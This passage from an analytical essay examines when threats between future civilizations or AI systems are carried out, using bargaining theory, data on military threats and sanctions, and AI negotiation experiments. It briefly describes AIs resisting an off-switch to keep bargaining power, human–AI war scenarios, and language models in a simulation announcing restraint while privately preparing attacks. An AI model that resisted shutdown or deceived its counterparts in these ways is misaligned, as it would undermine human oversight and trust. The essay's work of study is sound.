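An estimate might not change what the people most interested in threats would do. Gloor thinks that disagreements about priorities rarely depend on the probabilities of particular scenarios, because people who focus on suffering would act even if the probability were quite low, while people who give happiness equal weight would need it to be quite high. Suppose the threat share could be either 0.01% or 1%. For someone with a k of 1,000, the loss would be a tenth of achievable value at 0.01% and about ten times achievable value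 at 1%, and they would want to prevent threats either way. For someone with a k of 1, the loss would be 0.02% or 2%, and they would probably consider other dangers more urgent in both cases. With a k of 30, the loss would be 0.3% or 31%, so a better estimate of the share could change that person's priorities.

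## Why would well-informed parties ever carry out a threat?

An executed threat leaves both Alice and Bob worse off than many deals they could have made. If the groups bargaining over space are well informed and reason well, we might expect them to find such a deal every time, so p, the probability that a threat is executed, would be close to zero.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates it with two states that have to divide $100. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, and fighting costs each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each side on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The cost of fighting creates this range of acceptable deals, and a higher cost widens it.

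Fearon thinks many popular explanations of war fail because they show why a state might want to fight but not why it couldn't do better by bargaining. He thinks two explanations succeed. Each side may have information that it has reason to hide or distort, or the sides may be unable to bind themselves to keep a deal. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, logically possible but less convincing. Clifton and colleagues add a fourth, miscoordination, in which the parties lock in incompatible demands. They argue that these causes cover nearly every way that agents who maximize expected value could end up in a conflict they would all rather avoid. Advanced AI would probably weaken some causes much more than others.

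### Hidden information

Suppose Alice has committed to carrying out a threat if Bob refuses her demand, and carrying it out would cost her 1. The most Bob would pay to prevent the harm is either 10 or 30, and Alice considers the two equally likely. If she demands 10, he certainly pays. If she demands 30, she has a 50% chance of gaining 30 and a 50% chance of losing 1, which is worth 14.5 on average. She therefore demands 30, and half the time she has to carry out the threat.

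In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off. Alice would take the gamble if she thought Bob was more than about 35% likely to pay 30. In this example, she carries out her threats against the types of Bob who mind the harm least, so executed threats do less damage than the average threat would if carried out.

Alice learns nothing if Bob tells her that he would pay only 10, because a Bob who would pay 30 has every reason to say the same. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, the warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whatever it intended. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." A state can make its words more credible by mobilizing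 troops, but mobilization is convincing partly because it creates a real risk of war.

Sometimes a party can't correct its opponent's estimate of its strength without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians' estimate, but it would have had to reveal its war plans, which would have made them less likely to succeed.

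AI systems might be able to avoid both problems. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would then report only what the AIs needed to know to reach a deal, without revealing military secrets. Simply having the option to prove their strength can also lead parties to reveal how strong they are. When the strongest parties prove their strength, anyone who stays silent looks weaker than them, so the next strongest have a reason to prove theirs too, and so on. If parties can make disclosure conditional on an enforceable promise not to misuse the information, Clifton and colleagues say that an outcome without wasteful conflict is always available.

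They also give reasons why this might not happen. In the early years of advanced AI, a developer that paused to build more transparent systems might fall behind its rivals. AIs might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. And a large civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could learn it only through simulations that require a lot of computing power. The first two problems may pass as technology matures, but the third could persist into the far future.

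The early problems could be severe if the parties are humans and AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. Each side would find it unusually hard to estimate its chance of victory, because test scores don't translate into military odds, nobody has fought such a war before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to machines. Humans might also be so used to treating AIs as tools that they would not think of bargaining with them. If each side in the $100 example were certain of winning, war would look worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both.

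Sharing every fact might not remove such disagreements. Fearon adopts the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities, but Goldstein expects humans and AIs to analyze the same data differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a similar problem for two AIs. Evidence about another agent's mind may fit several models of it, so AIs that start with different assumptions can disagree about whether a threat is credible. A target that thinks the threat is a bluff will refuse, and the other side may then carry it out.

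### How much hidden information can cost

Economists have worked out how much value hidden information must destroy in ordinary trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may value it more, each of whom knows only their own valuation. If trade is voluntary, nobody subsidizes it, and the possible valuations overlap, no procedure can ensure that every worthwhile sale goes through.

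Schottmüller (2023) gives the standard example in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a sale as zero. The best possible procedure permits a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If it also permitted sales with smaller gains, the traders could exaggerate without enough risk of losing the sale. The average gain is then 9/64, so the traders lose about 16% of the possible gain because of hidden information.

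About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail in this example. They account for only 16% of the potential gains because the two valuations are closest in those sales.

The 16% loss comes from trades that never happen, and nothing is destroyed. When a sale fails, the seller still has the object and the buyer still has the money. In the formula A + G − L, such failures reduce only G, the gains from compromise, so the 16% is not a forecast of how much achievable value executed threats would destroy. Real bargainers may also do worse than the best procedure. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, a study of wholesale used-car sales, estimated that 12–23% of the available gains were lost, and attributed only part of that loss to hidden information.

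The size of the loss depends on how much the parties' possible valuations overlap. If everyone knew that the buyer valued the object more than the seller did, a fixed price between the two ranges would suit both, and they would lose nothing. The same applies to war. In Fearon's example, both states would accept an even split as long as each one's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. If war cost each side $50 instead of $20, both would accept an even split whatever their chances were, so hidden information about military strength would no longer matter.

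Two other results suggest that groups dividing space could do better than the seller and buyer. Schottmüller finds that vaguer information can help. Traders who don't know their exact valuations have less to misrepresent. If the buyer knows only whether the object is worth more than 1/3 to him, and the seller knows only whether her cost is below 2/3, a fixed price of 1/2 secures about 89% of the possible gains. More elaborate arrangements secure up to 97.5%. Schottmüller also cites a 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer that the inefficiency can disappear if both parties own a share of the object from the start. Unclaimed galaxies might fit that case if the groups accept that each of them has some claim.

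### Deals that nobody can enforce

Two parties can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose two states share 100 units of resources in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, each side loses 20 units and the winner takes everything in both periods. The stronger state has a 90% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second, because its rival is growing quickly.

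Fighting now is worth 160 to the declining state (90% of 200, minus 20). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, its rival can take everything because the declining state would no longer gain from fighting, so the declining state attacks in the first. Both states would have preferred a binding deal that gave the declining state 170 of the 200 units and its rival 30, but the rival would have no reason to honor the deal once it was strong.

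Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several commitment problems that seem different, including preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger. Goldstein expects such shifts between humans and AIs, because AI abilities can jump suddenly and AIs may help to improve themselves. A compromise could itself shift power. For instance, an AI that agreed to an off-switch would be in a weaker position in every later negotiation with humans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends the argument to rival states, which might attack a competitor before AI gives it a decisive advantage.

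The problem of indivisible prizes also depends on enforcement. Two countries that both want a holy site could draw lots for it, and both would prefer the lottery to a war. But once they know the result, the loser may have no reason to accept it. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is the inability to commit. Galaxies are easy to divide, and groups with binding contracts could draw lots for anything that is hard to divide.

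Mature AI could largely remove this cause of conflict. Clifton and colleagues describe how two AIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But the same technology would make threats more credible, because a well-informed Bob can ignore Alice's threat only if she is free to back down. Clifton and colleagues warn that modest improvements in credibility could therefore lead to more threats and greater losses, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate both of Fearon's main problems.

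Binding commitments could also make an executed threat last longer. Powell points out that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, so hidden information doesn't explain well why they keep fighting. Similarly, Alice would gain nothing from continuing to harm animals for thousands of years after Bob had refused. But if she had handed the job to machines that nobody could call back, the harm would continue anyway.

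### Commitments made too early

Parties could make incompatible commitments even if they were perfectly honest and enforcement were perfect. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both could lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. Together, they would then be committed to taking 120% of the resource.

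Waiting would avoid this, but it lets the other party commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash. An agent that cares only about future consequences will give in to commitments it already knows about, so each agent wants to commit first and may do so before it has thought carefully.

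Kokotajlo gives an example in which both agents mean to be fair. Two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

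The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can easily disagree when one side has a linear view and the other a bounded one. Suppose Alice's value rises in proportion to her share of space, while Bob's rises until he has half and then stops, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each of them half of space, so Alice gets 50% of her maximum value and Bob gets 100% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice two-thirds of space and Bob one-third, so each gets two-thirds of their maximum. If Alice insists on two-thirds and Bob on half, their demands add up to 117% of the available space, even though each demand is fair under a respectable theory.

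Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might make bad commitments even if they see the danger, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, when it knows less, although they would benefit collectively from learning more first. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

Agents could also make their commitments conditional. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent chooses a "program" that responds to the other's program, so neither has to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. But conditional commitments don't remove the incentive to stay ignorant. If Alice knows that Bob will look at her program before he chooses his own, she can demand more, since he will probably adjust to whatever he finds. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking. DiGiovanni describes agents that deliberately prevent themselves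 from learning about each other's commitments, to show that nobody can influence them that way. If Alice and Bob both do this, they may discover too late that she has demanded 50% and he has demanded 70%.

### Why worse threats could mean smaller losses

A simple game shows how the frequency of such clashes might depend on the harm they do. Two AIs have 100 units to divide, and both value resources linearly. Each commits to demand either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they asked for. If both demand 40, they share the remainder and get 50 each. If both demand 60, neither gets any of the 100 units, and each also suffers a harm of L. (In this game, L is the harm to one side from one clash, not the total loss in A + G − L.)

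Suppose the other side demands 60 with probability q. Demanding 60 is then worth 60(1 − q) − Lq on average, and demanding 40 is worth 50(1 − q) + 40q. The two are equally good when

q = 10/(50 + L)

If both sides demand 60 with this probability, neither can do better by changing its strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always demands 60 and the other always demands 40. These never lead to a clash, but the sides would need to know in advance which of them will demand 60.

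Clashes occur with probability q², and the two sides together lose 100 + 2L in each one, so the expected joint loss is 200/(50 + L). The last column of the table shows what the loss would be if 1% of bargains ended in a clash regardless of how harmful clashes were.

| Harm to each side in a clash (L) | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Expected joint loss in equilibrium | Expected joint loss if 1% of bargains clash |
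|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.25% | 1 | 4 |
| 450 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.4 | 10 |
| 950 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 20 |

In equilibrium, worse threats lead to smaller expected losses. When L rises from 0 to 150, the loss from a clash quadruples, but a clash becomes one-sixteenth as likely, so the expected loss falls from 4 to 1. If this pattern held for threats over space, people who consider the threatened harms extremely bad might have little to fear, because the parties would be so careful to avoid them.

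That conclusion relies on both sides fearing a clash. In the Alice and Bob example, an executed threat hurts Alice very little and Bob a great deal. Suppose L is 0 for Alice and 150 for Bob. In the equilibrium where both sides vary their demands, Alice demands 60 in 5% of cases and Bob does so in 20%. Each side must make this demand just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its options, so Bob, who has more to lose, makes it four times as often. It is hard to believe that real victims would behave this way, which is a reason to doubt the equilibrium as a forecast.

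### What if the parties misjudge each other?

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk object more generally to assuming that agents play an equilibrium. In a 2026 entry in the center's *Research* list, they argue that this assumption is confused and gets in the way of work on preventing conflict. They recommend asking what agents might believe about each other and what those beliefs would lead them to do.

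In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best response to what the other actually does. To reach one, the sides have to predict each other well, but the incentive to commit early is also an incentive not to find out what the other side will do. An AI could study its rival's past bargains, but these might be a poor guide, because most would have involved lower stakes and the rival may have changed its reasoning since. An AI could also ask what it would do in its rival's place, but that works well only if the two reason in much the same way, and agents can all be rational without being that similar.

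In the game, a side that relies on its beliefs will demand 60 whenever it thinks the other's chance of demanding 60 is below 10/(50 + L). If L is 150, the threshold is 5%, so two sides that both put the chance at 2% will both demand 60 and clash. If L were 950, the threshold would be 1%, and both would demand 40. More harmful threats can therefore deter even parties that misjudge each other, but only if each party gives the other some chance of demanding 60.

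The expected loss falls as threats get worse only if clashes become rarer faster than they become more destructive. The likelihood of some conflicts might not depend on the stakes. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that misread the other side's actions and punish a violation that never happened. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of an American missile attack and correctly judged it to be an error. If a fixed share of bargains ended in mistaken punishment, the expected loss would rise with L, as in the last column of the table.

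A mixture of careful and stubborn parties may be more realistic. Suppose 2% of parties demand 60 whatever the consequences, and everyone else knows this and bargains carefully. Until L reaches 450, the stubborn parties make no difference, because the others compensate by demanding 60 less often. Above 450, all the careful parties demand 40, and clashes occur only when two stubborn parties meet, which happens once in 2,500 bargains. Because that rate no longer falls as threats get worse, the expected joint loss rises from 0.4 when L is 450 to 0.8 when L is 950 and 8 when L is 9,950.

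For people with a high badness ratio, k, the share of stubborn parties could therefore matter more than how well everyone else bargains. Parties might be stubborn because they locked in demands early, or because of what they value. Clifton and colleagues discuss spiteful agents, which want others to do badly, and unforgiving ones, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept a different settlement. They consider it unlikely that an agent would be so extreme that it would lose nothing from conflict, but milder forms of these preferences would also make agreement harder.

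Such preferences could arise by accident. If developers select AIs for outperforming their opponents, an AI can succeed by harming its opponents as well as by doing better itself. Some biologists think evolution favored spite for a similar reason. In the game, reducing the share of stubborn parties from 2% to 1% would cut the expected loss at L = 9,950 from 8 to 2, because two stubborn parties would meet only a quarter as often.

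## How often are threats carried out among humans and current AI systems, and at what cost?

The earlier examples used invented values for p, the chance that a threat is executed. The closest real cases are threats between governments, and political scientists have recorded hundreds of them. Governments carry out their threats far more often than the 2% assumed earlier, but the harms they threaten are much milder than those an extorter in space could create. Experiments with AI systems are newer and smaller, and they provide more evidence about how readily models escalate than about how often models carry out threats.

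### Military threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) describes 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused. Political scientists call such threats compellent because they aim to make the target act, unlike deterrent threats, which aim to stop it from acting. Alice's demand for Bob's resources would be compellent. The target met the demand in full in 87 of the 210 cases (41%).

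A refusal didn't always lead to an attack. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove its forces out. But when Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979, the American threat to use force faded, and Iran released them in 1981 for other reasons. States that made threats also sometimes used force before the target complied. In 1968, Czechoslovakia gave in to the Soviet demand to reverse its political reforms only after minor combat.

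We can put rough limits on the execution rate by comparing two definitions of success. *Standoffs*, an analysis of how nuclear weapons affect the same threats, counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. A little over 30% of the threats meet this definition, compared with 41% when full compliance counts with or without force. The difference suggests that in about a tenth of all cases, the target complied in full but the challenger also used force. Challengers therefore used force in somewhere between about 10% and 70% of cases. Sechser recorded whether each challenger used force, so researchers could get an exact count from his data. Even that count would include some limited attacks that fell well short of the threatened harm.

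Compliance varied a lot with who made the threat and how:

| Threats in Sechser's data | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger mobilized troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger had higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger had lower military spending | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
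| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 46% |

Shows of force may have convinced targets that the challenger was serious, or leaders may have mobilized mainly when they already cared enough to fight. The lower success rate of strong challengers is more surprising. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes it to reputation. States usually threaten much weaker targets, but a target that appeases an aggressor can expect more demands, so it has a reason to resist even when resisting would hurt it. Groups dividing space would face the same problem if many of them could make demands on the same victim. For example, Bob might refuse Alice mainly because ten others were waiting to see whether he gave in.

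Nuclear weapons didn't make threats more successful. In *Standoffs*, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded without force 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes of the dispute. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. *Standoffs* argues that nuclear threats lack credibility because a state that used nuclear weapons to win a border dispute would suffer enormous diplomatic and economic harm over something that rarely matters to its survival.

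That explanation wouldn't apply to Bob's case. Alice might lose very little by running her cruel farms, and a binding commitment would make her threat credible even if she stood to lose a lot. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that groups with commitment technology would also refrain from carrying out their worst threats. The sample is also small. The data contain 49 instances of a nuclear-armed state joining in a compellent threat. Even if all 49 had been real nuclear threats, the absence of any attack would be consistent with each having up to about a 6% chance of being carried out. But leaders rarely mentioned nuclear weapons, so the number of real nuclear threats was much smaller.

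Other counts of military threats give success rates in the same broad range. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) found that American attempts to coerce other states between 1991 and 2018 failed as often as they succeeded. Deterrent threats seem to succeed slightly more often. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett judged that 34 of 58 such threats succeeded, or almost 60% (discussed in Fearon 2002). Critics objected that some of the supposed attackers may never have planned to attack, which would inflate the figure. Compellent threats are less open to that objection, since a target rarely intends to give up the disputed thing anyway.

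### Economic sanctions

Economic sanctions resemble Alice's threat more closely than an invasion does. A government that cuts off trade usually hurts its own economy as well as the target's, and the damage doesn't give the government what it demanded. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases in which governments threatened sanctions, imposed them, or both. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567 (40%).

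The execution rate is lower than 60%, because governments imposed some of the sanctions without threatening them first. Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, a lecture on the same dataset, considers only the cases that began with a threat and reports that governments imposed sanctions in slightly more than half of them.

Morgan and colleagues found that targets yielded at least partly in 27% of all cases, or 38% of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these rates to 41% and 56%. Of the 576 successes under this broader definition, 262 came before any sanctions and 314 came afterwards, so in more than half of these successes the sender had already started to do harm.

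Of the 567 threats that governments didn't carry out, 262 ended in early concessions or settlements. In the other 305 or so, the sender backed down, the dispute reached a stalemate, or the outcome is unknown. Governments carried out at least as many threats as they didn't, so they imposed sanctions on roughly two-thirds of the targets that didn't concede or settle early.

Binding commitments would remove the remaining third, because Alice could no longer back down. The chance of execution would then equal the chance that the target refuses. Fewer than a quarter of sanctions threats brought a known settlement before the sender acted, and slightly more than 30% of military threats brought full compliance without force. If all these threats had been binding and the targets had responded the same way, senders would have carried out around 70% or more of them. Targets would surely take binding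 threats more seriously, but even when military threats came with a show of force, half the targets didn't comply in full.

Sanctions data offer some support for the idea that people carry out severe threats less often. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* reports that threats worked much better when the sanctions would have cost the target more. This fits the bargaining game in which larger harms made both sides more careful, although the nuclear record doesn't show the same pattern. The two findings are compatible if a threat's success depends on how much the target would lose relative to the threatener. A trade embargo can hurt a small country while costing a large one little, whereas a nuclear attack would be disastrous for both sides. Threats over space would probably be more like embargoes in this respect, so extorters might get more compliance than nuclear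 powers have.

The dataset's execution rate is hard to apply to other settings. A statement by one legislator can count as a threat, and coders treated a threat as finished if they found no mention of sanctions for a year, so many of the unexecuted threats may not have been serious. The United States was the main sender in about 48% of cases, so the averages partly reflect U.S. behavior. A single policy can also produce dozens of cases. After the International Criminal Court was created, the United States threatened many of the court's members to make them sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. These disputes account for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005.

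### What the records leave out

Sechser warns that older datasets of disputes and crises may miss threats that brought immediate compliance, as well as threats that the target ignored. His own dataset includes only explicit demands, so it leaves out cases in which a weak state gives up a claim because it can guess what its neighbor would do. Including all these unrecorded successes would lower the share of threats that people carry out.

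Leaving silent successes out of the record need not bias the expected loss. The threat share depends on the number of threats, n, multiplied by the fraction carried out, p. Adding 100 silent successes to 100 recorded threats would double n and halve p, so the number of executed threats would stay the same. The estimate would be too high only if someone took p from the historical record and combined it with an n that includes silent threats.

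Parties also choose which threats to make. A government that expects a refusal and doesn't want to fight will usually keep quiet, so the recorded threats are ones that seemed worth the risk. A forecast for groups that choose in the same way needs no correction for this, but AI systems that could predict refusals better than governments do would make fewer threats that fail, which would lower p. Some threats are meant to be refused. Austria's leaders wrote their 1914 ultimatum to Serbia harshly because they hoped Serbia would refuse and give them a justification for war. Sechser's data begin after that crisis, but he deliberately kept threats that may have been insincere. Such threats raise the execution rate, and the harm they lead to would often have occurred without any threat, so anyone who estimates losses from war separately would count it twice.

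Military threats also differ in that a state can often gain by carrying them out. In Sechser's data, 59% of the threats involved demands for territory or for troops to withdraw from it. If the target refuses to hand over a province, the challenger can try to take it. Alice gets none of Bob's resources by harming animals, so without a binding commitment she has less reason to follow through than a state seeking territory. The military figures are probably too high for this kind of extortion if Alice can back down, and could be too low if she can't.

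Given the human evidence, a p of 2% seems optimistic for threats that nobody can withdraw. It could still be right if groups rarely threatened anyone who might refuse, or if the threatened harms were so severe that almost everyone gave in. Either way, there would be more extortion, because victims would be giving in.

### What violence costs today

The 2025 Global Peace Index, published by the Institute for Economics & Peace, gives the broadest estimate of what human conflict costs. It put the economic impact of violence in 2024 at about $20 trillion, or 11.6% of world output. Nearly three-quarters of that was spending on armed forces and internal security. The rest, about 3% of world output, still includes private security as well as murders and other crimes that have little to do with threats between groups.

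Resources spent on soldiers and guards can't do good elsewhere, but they don't create the things that victims most hate. If a future civilization spent 8% of its resources on protection, the loss would be 0.08 whatever the badness ratio, k. If it spent the same 8% on creating the worst things possible, the loss would be 0.16 when k is 1 and about 8 when k is 100. The human record suggests that guarding against violence can use up more resources than violence destroys, but it gives little idea of how bad the destruction would be on moral views that give suffering extra weight.

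Economic figures are especially poor evidence about deliberate cruelty. They include the cost of injuries and ruined buildings, but a month of torture may cost the economy less than a burned factory. Governments also tend to threaten with bombs and trade restrictions they already have for other purposes, and they rarely work out what a target would find worst and then build it. An extorter with advanced technology could do that, so estimates of the harm from each executed threat in the future would probably be far too low if they were based on the cost of today's.

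Human threats also tend to end. Morgan and colleagues found that about half of sanctions cases with a known end date lasted less than a year and 95% less than nine years. Governments change, and those imposing sanctions lose interest or decide that the pressure isn't working. They can stop because people are still in charge, but nobody could stop Alice's threat if she had handed it to machines that couldn't be called back.

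### Nuclear crises between language models

The most detailed recent experiment on threats between AI systems is the simulated nuclear crisis in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

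In each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. These didn't have to match, so a model could announce restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

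Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats highly credible. This is the opposite of what the show-of-force figures for states might lead us to expect, and a reason not to assume that credible threats always produce concessions.

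People sometimes react to threats in the same way. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, review cases in which threats or attacks between states seemed to strengthen the target's resolve, and propose that concerns about reputation and honor explain it. They also consider alternatives, such as hidden factors that cause both the threat and the resistance. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be imitating this behavior without having a reputation to defend.

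Payne doesn't calculate an execution rate from these results, and the experiment's design would make one hard to interpret. Every game ended with a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. A player that expects either victory or defeat has less reason to settle than groups that could each get most of what they want. The accidents also added some escalation that no model chose. Most importantly, no real city was at risk. Earlier work that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This suggests the experiment overstates how readily the same models would escalate if the stakes were real.

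The results also changed sharply with the rules. With a deadline, Claude's win rate against other models fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. In an earlier study by Payne and a colleague, based on nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, OpenAI's models were so cooperative that hostile opponents could exploit them. A rate measured in one game may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another, and an even poorer guide to how later systems would bargain over resources that last for billions of years.

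### Do models make unwise commitments?

The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing whether models take an earlier step toward executed threats by making or recommending commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. These improvements are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An AI that has irrevocably promised to fight can no longer agree to this.

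The tests check whether a model endorses an irreversible commitment without considering safer options, sometimes because a user asked for one. They also check whether it misunderstands how the other side would respond, or decides in a hurry when it has time to learn more. The researchers plan to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents, including Payne's crisis simulation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow and rough criteria for deciding which behavior is clearly bad.

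The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests but gives no failure rate. In its research agenda, the center considers it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones.

A small fraction could still matter a great deal if the failures coincide. In the earlier game, where 2% of parties were stubborn, two stubborn parties met in only one bargain in 2,500. But if the parties are copies of the same model, or learned from similar data, both may fail in the same situations. At the extreme, they would always fail together and clash in one bargain in 50. Testing one model at a time can't show whether failures coincide. To help estimate p, researchers would need to have pairs of models negotiate with each other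 and count how often both commit to incompatible demands.

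## Could advanced civilizations prevent threats from being carried out?

Governments carry out a large share of their threats. But they can't prove in advance how they would respond to a threat, and they have few harmless ways to resolve a failed negotiation. Advanced civilizations might have better options, such as committing to refuse every threat, redirecting threats at something harmless, accepting the result of a simulated war, or banning threats by law. Some of these would reduce the number of threats (n), some the chance that a threat is carried out (p), and some only the harm that an executed threat does.

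### Refusing to give in

Nobody gains by threatening a target that never pays. In the Alice and Bob example, Alice gains 10 if Bob pays and loses 1 if she has to carry out her threat. If she can't back down and Bob pays with probability x, her expected gain from the threat is 10x − (1 − x), which is positive only if x is above 1/11. Bob can therefore deter her by refusing more than 10/11 of the time (about 91%), as long as she knows he will.

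Once Alice has made a binding threat, however, Bob would do better to pay 10 than to suffer a harm of 50. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a sufficiently intelligent Bob would refuse anyway. They favor logical decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that works best given that others can predict it. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky 2013) proposes that a rational agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. That rules out paying a blackmailer, who would come out ahead. Soares stresses that such agents choose their policy to get the most of what they want, not because they like cooperating.

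Refusing to give in reduces the number of threats but makes those that remain more likely to be carried out. Suppose 100 groups could make binding threats against Bob. If all of them threaten him and he gives in half the time, they carry out 50 threats. If he never gives in, and 95 groups foresee this and don't threaten him, the other five carry out their threats. That does a tenth of the harm, and Bob also avoids the losses from giving in. But if 60 groups misjudged him, they would carry out 60 threats, which is worse than if he had given in half the time.

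Misjudgments might be common, because Alice will threaten Bob if she thinks there is even a 10% chance that he will pay. She might also threaten him for the sake of her reputation. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes the next one more credible. Its author expects that sending this signal would hurt the threatener in most cases, but considers this far from clear.

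If Bob benefits from refusing no matter what Alice does, the same reasoning supports her threatening no matter what he does. If both adopt such policies, she carries out the threat. A reader made this objection to Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a post that defends Yudkowsky's approach. The reader accepted that something such as cooperation among targets might give them an advantage, but thought that other factors might favor threateners.

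*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes a similar point about "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning about their situation. These agents still have the incentive described earlier to keep their decisions independent of each other's. But DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, so he objects more to the arguments for optimism than to their conclusion.

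Some of the disagreement is about how far to trust superintelligence in general. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) describes Yudkowsky as holding that superintelligent agents will surely be clever enough to coordinate. Soto agrees that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but doubts that coordination is necessarily one of them. He suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would more often fail to coordinate.

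To refuse threats, Bob also has to recognize them. Samin agrees with a reader that a harmful action isn't a threat if the other side would take it anyway for its own benefit. A bank that repossesses a house, for example, is protecting its money. Giving way to such harms is reasonable, just as a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder. Another reader noted that this gives extorters a reason to make their threats look like harms that would happen anyway. Alice might create successors who sincerely enjoy running cruel farms, then let them charge Bob for stopping. Samin replies that agents should also refuse anyone whose preferences were shaped to extract a concession. But Bob would then need to know how Alice's successors got their preferences, and he might not be able to tell from seeing the farms.

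### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Always refusing unfair demands destroys a lot of value when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide. Bob thinks each should get 50, but Alice demands 60. If he always accepts, everyone will demand 60 from him, but if he always refuses, they both get nothing.

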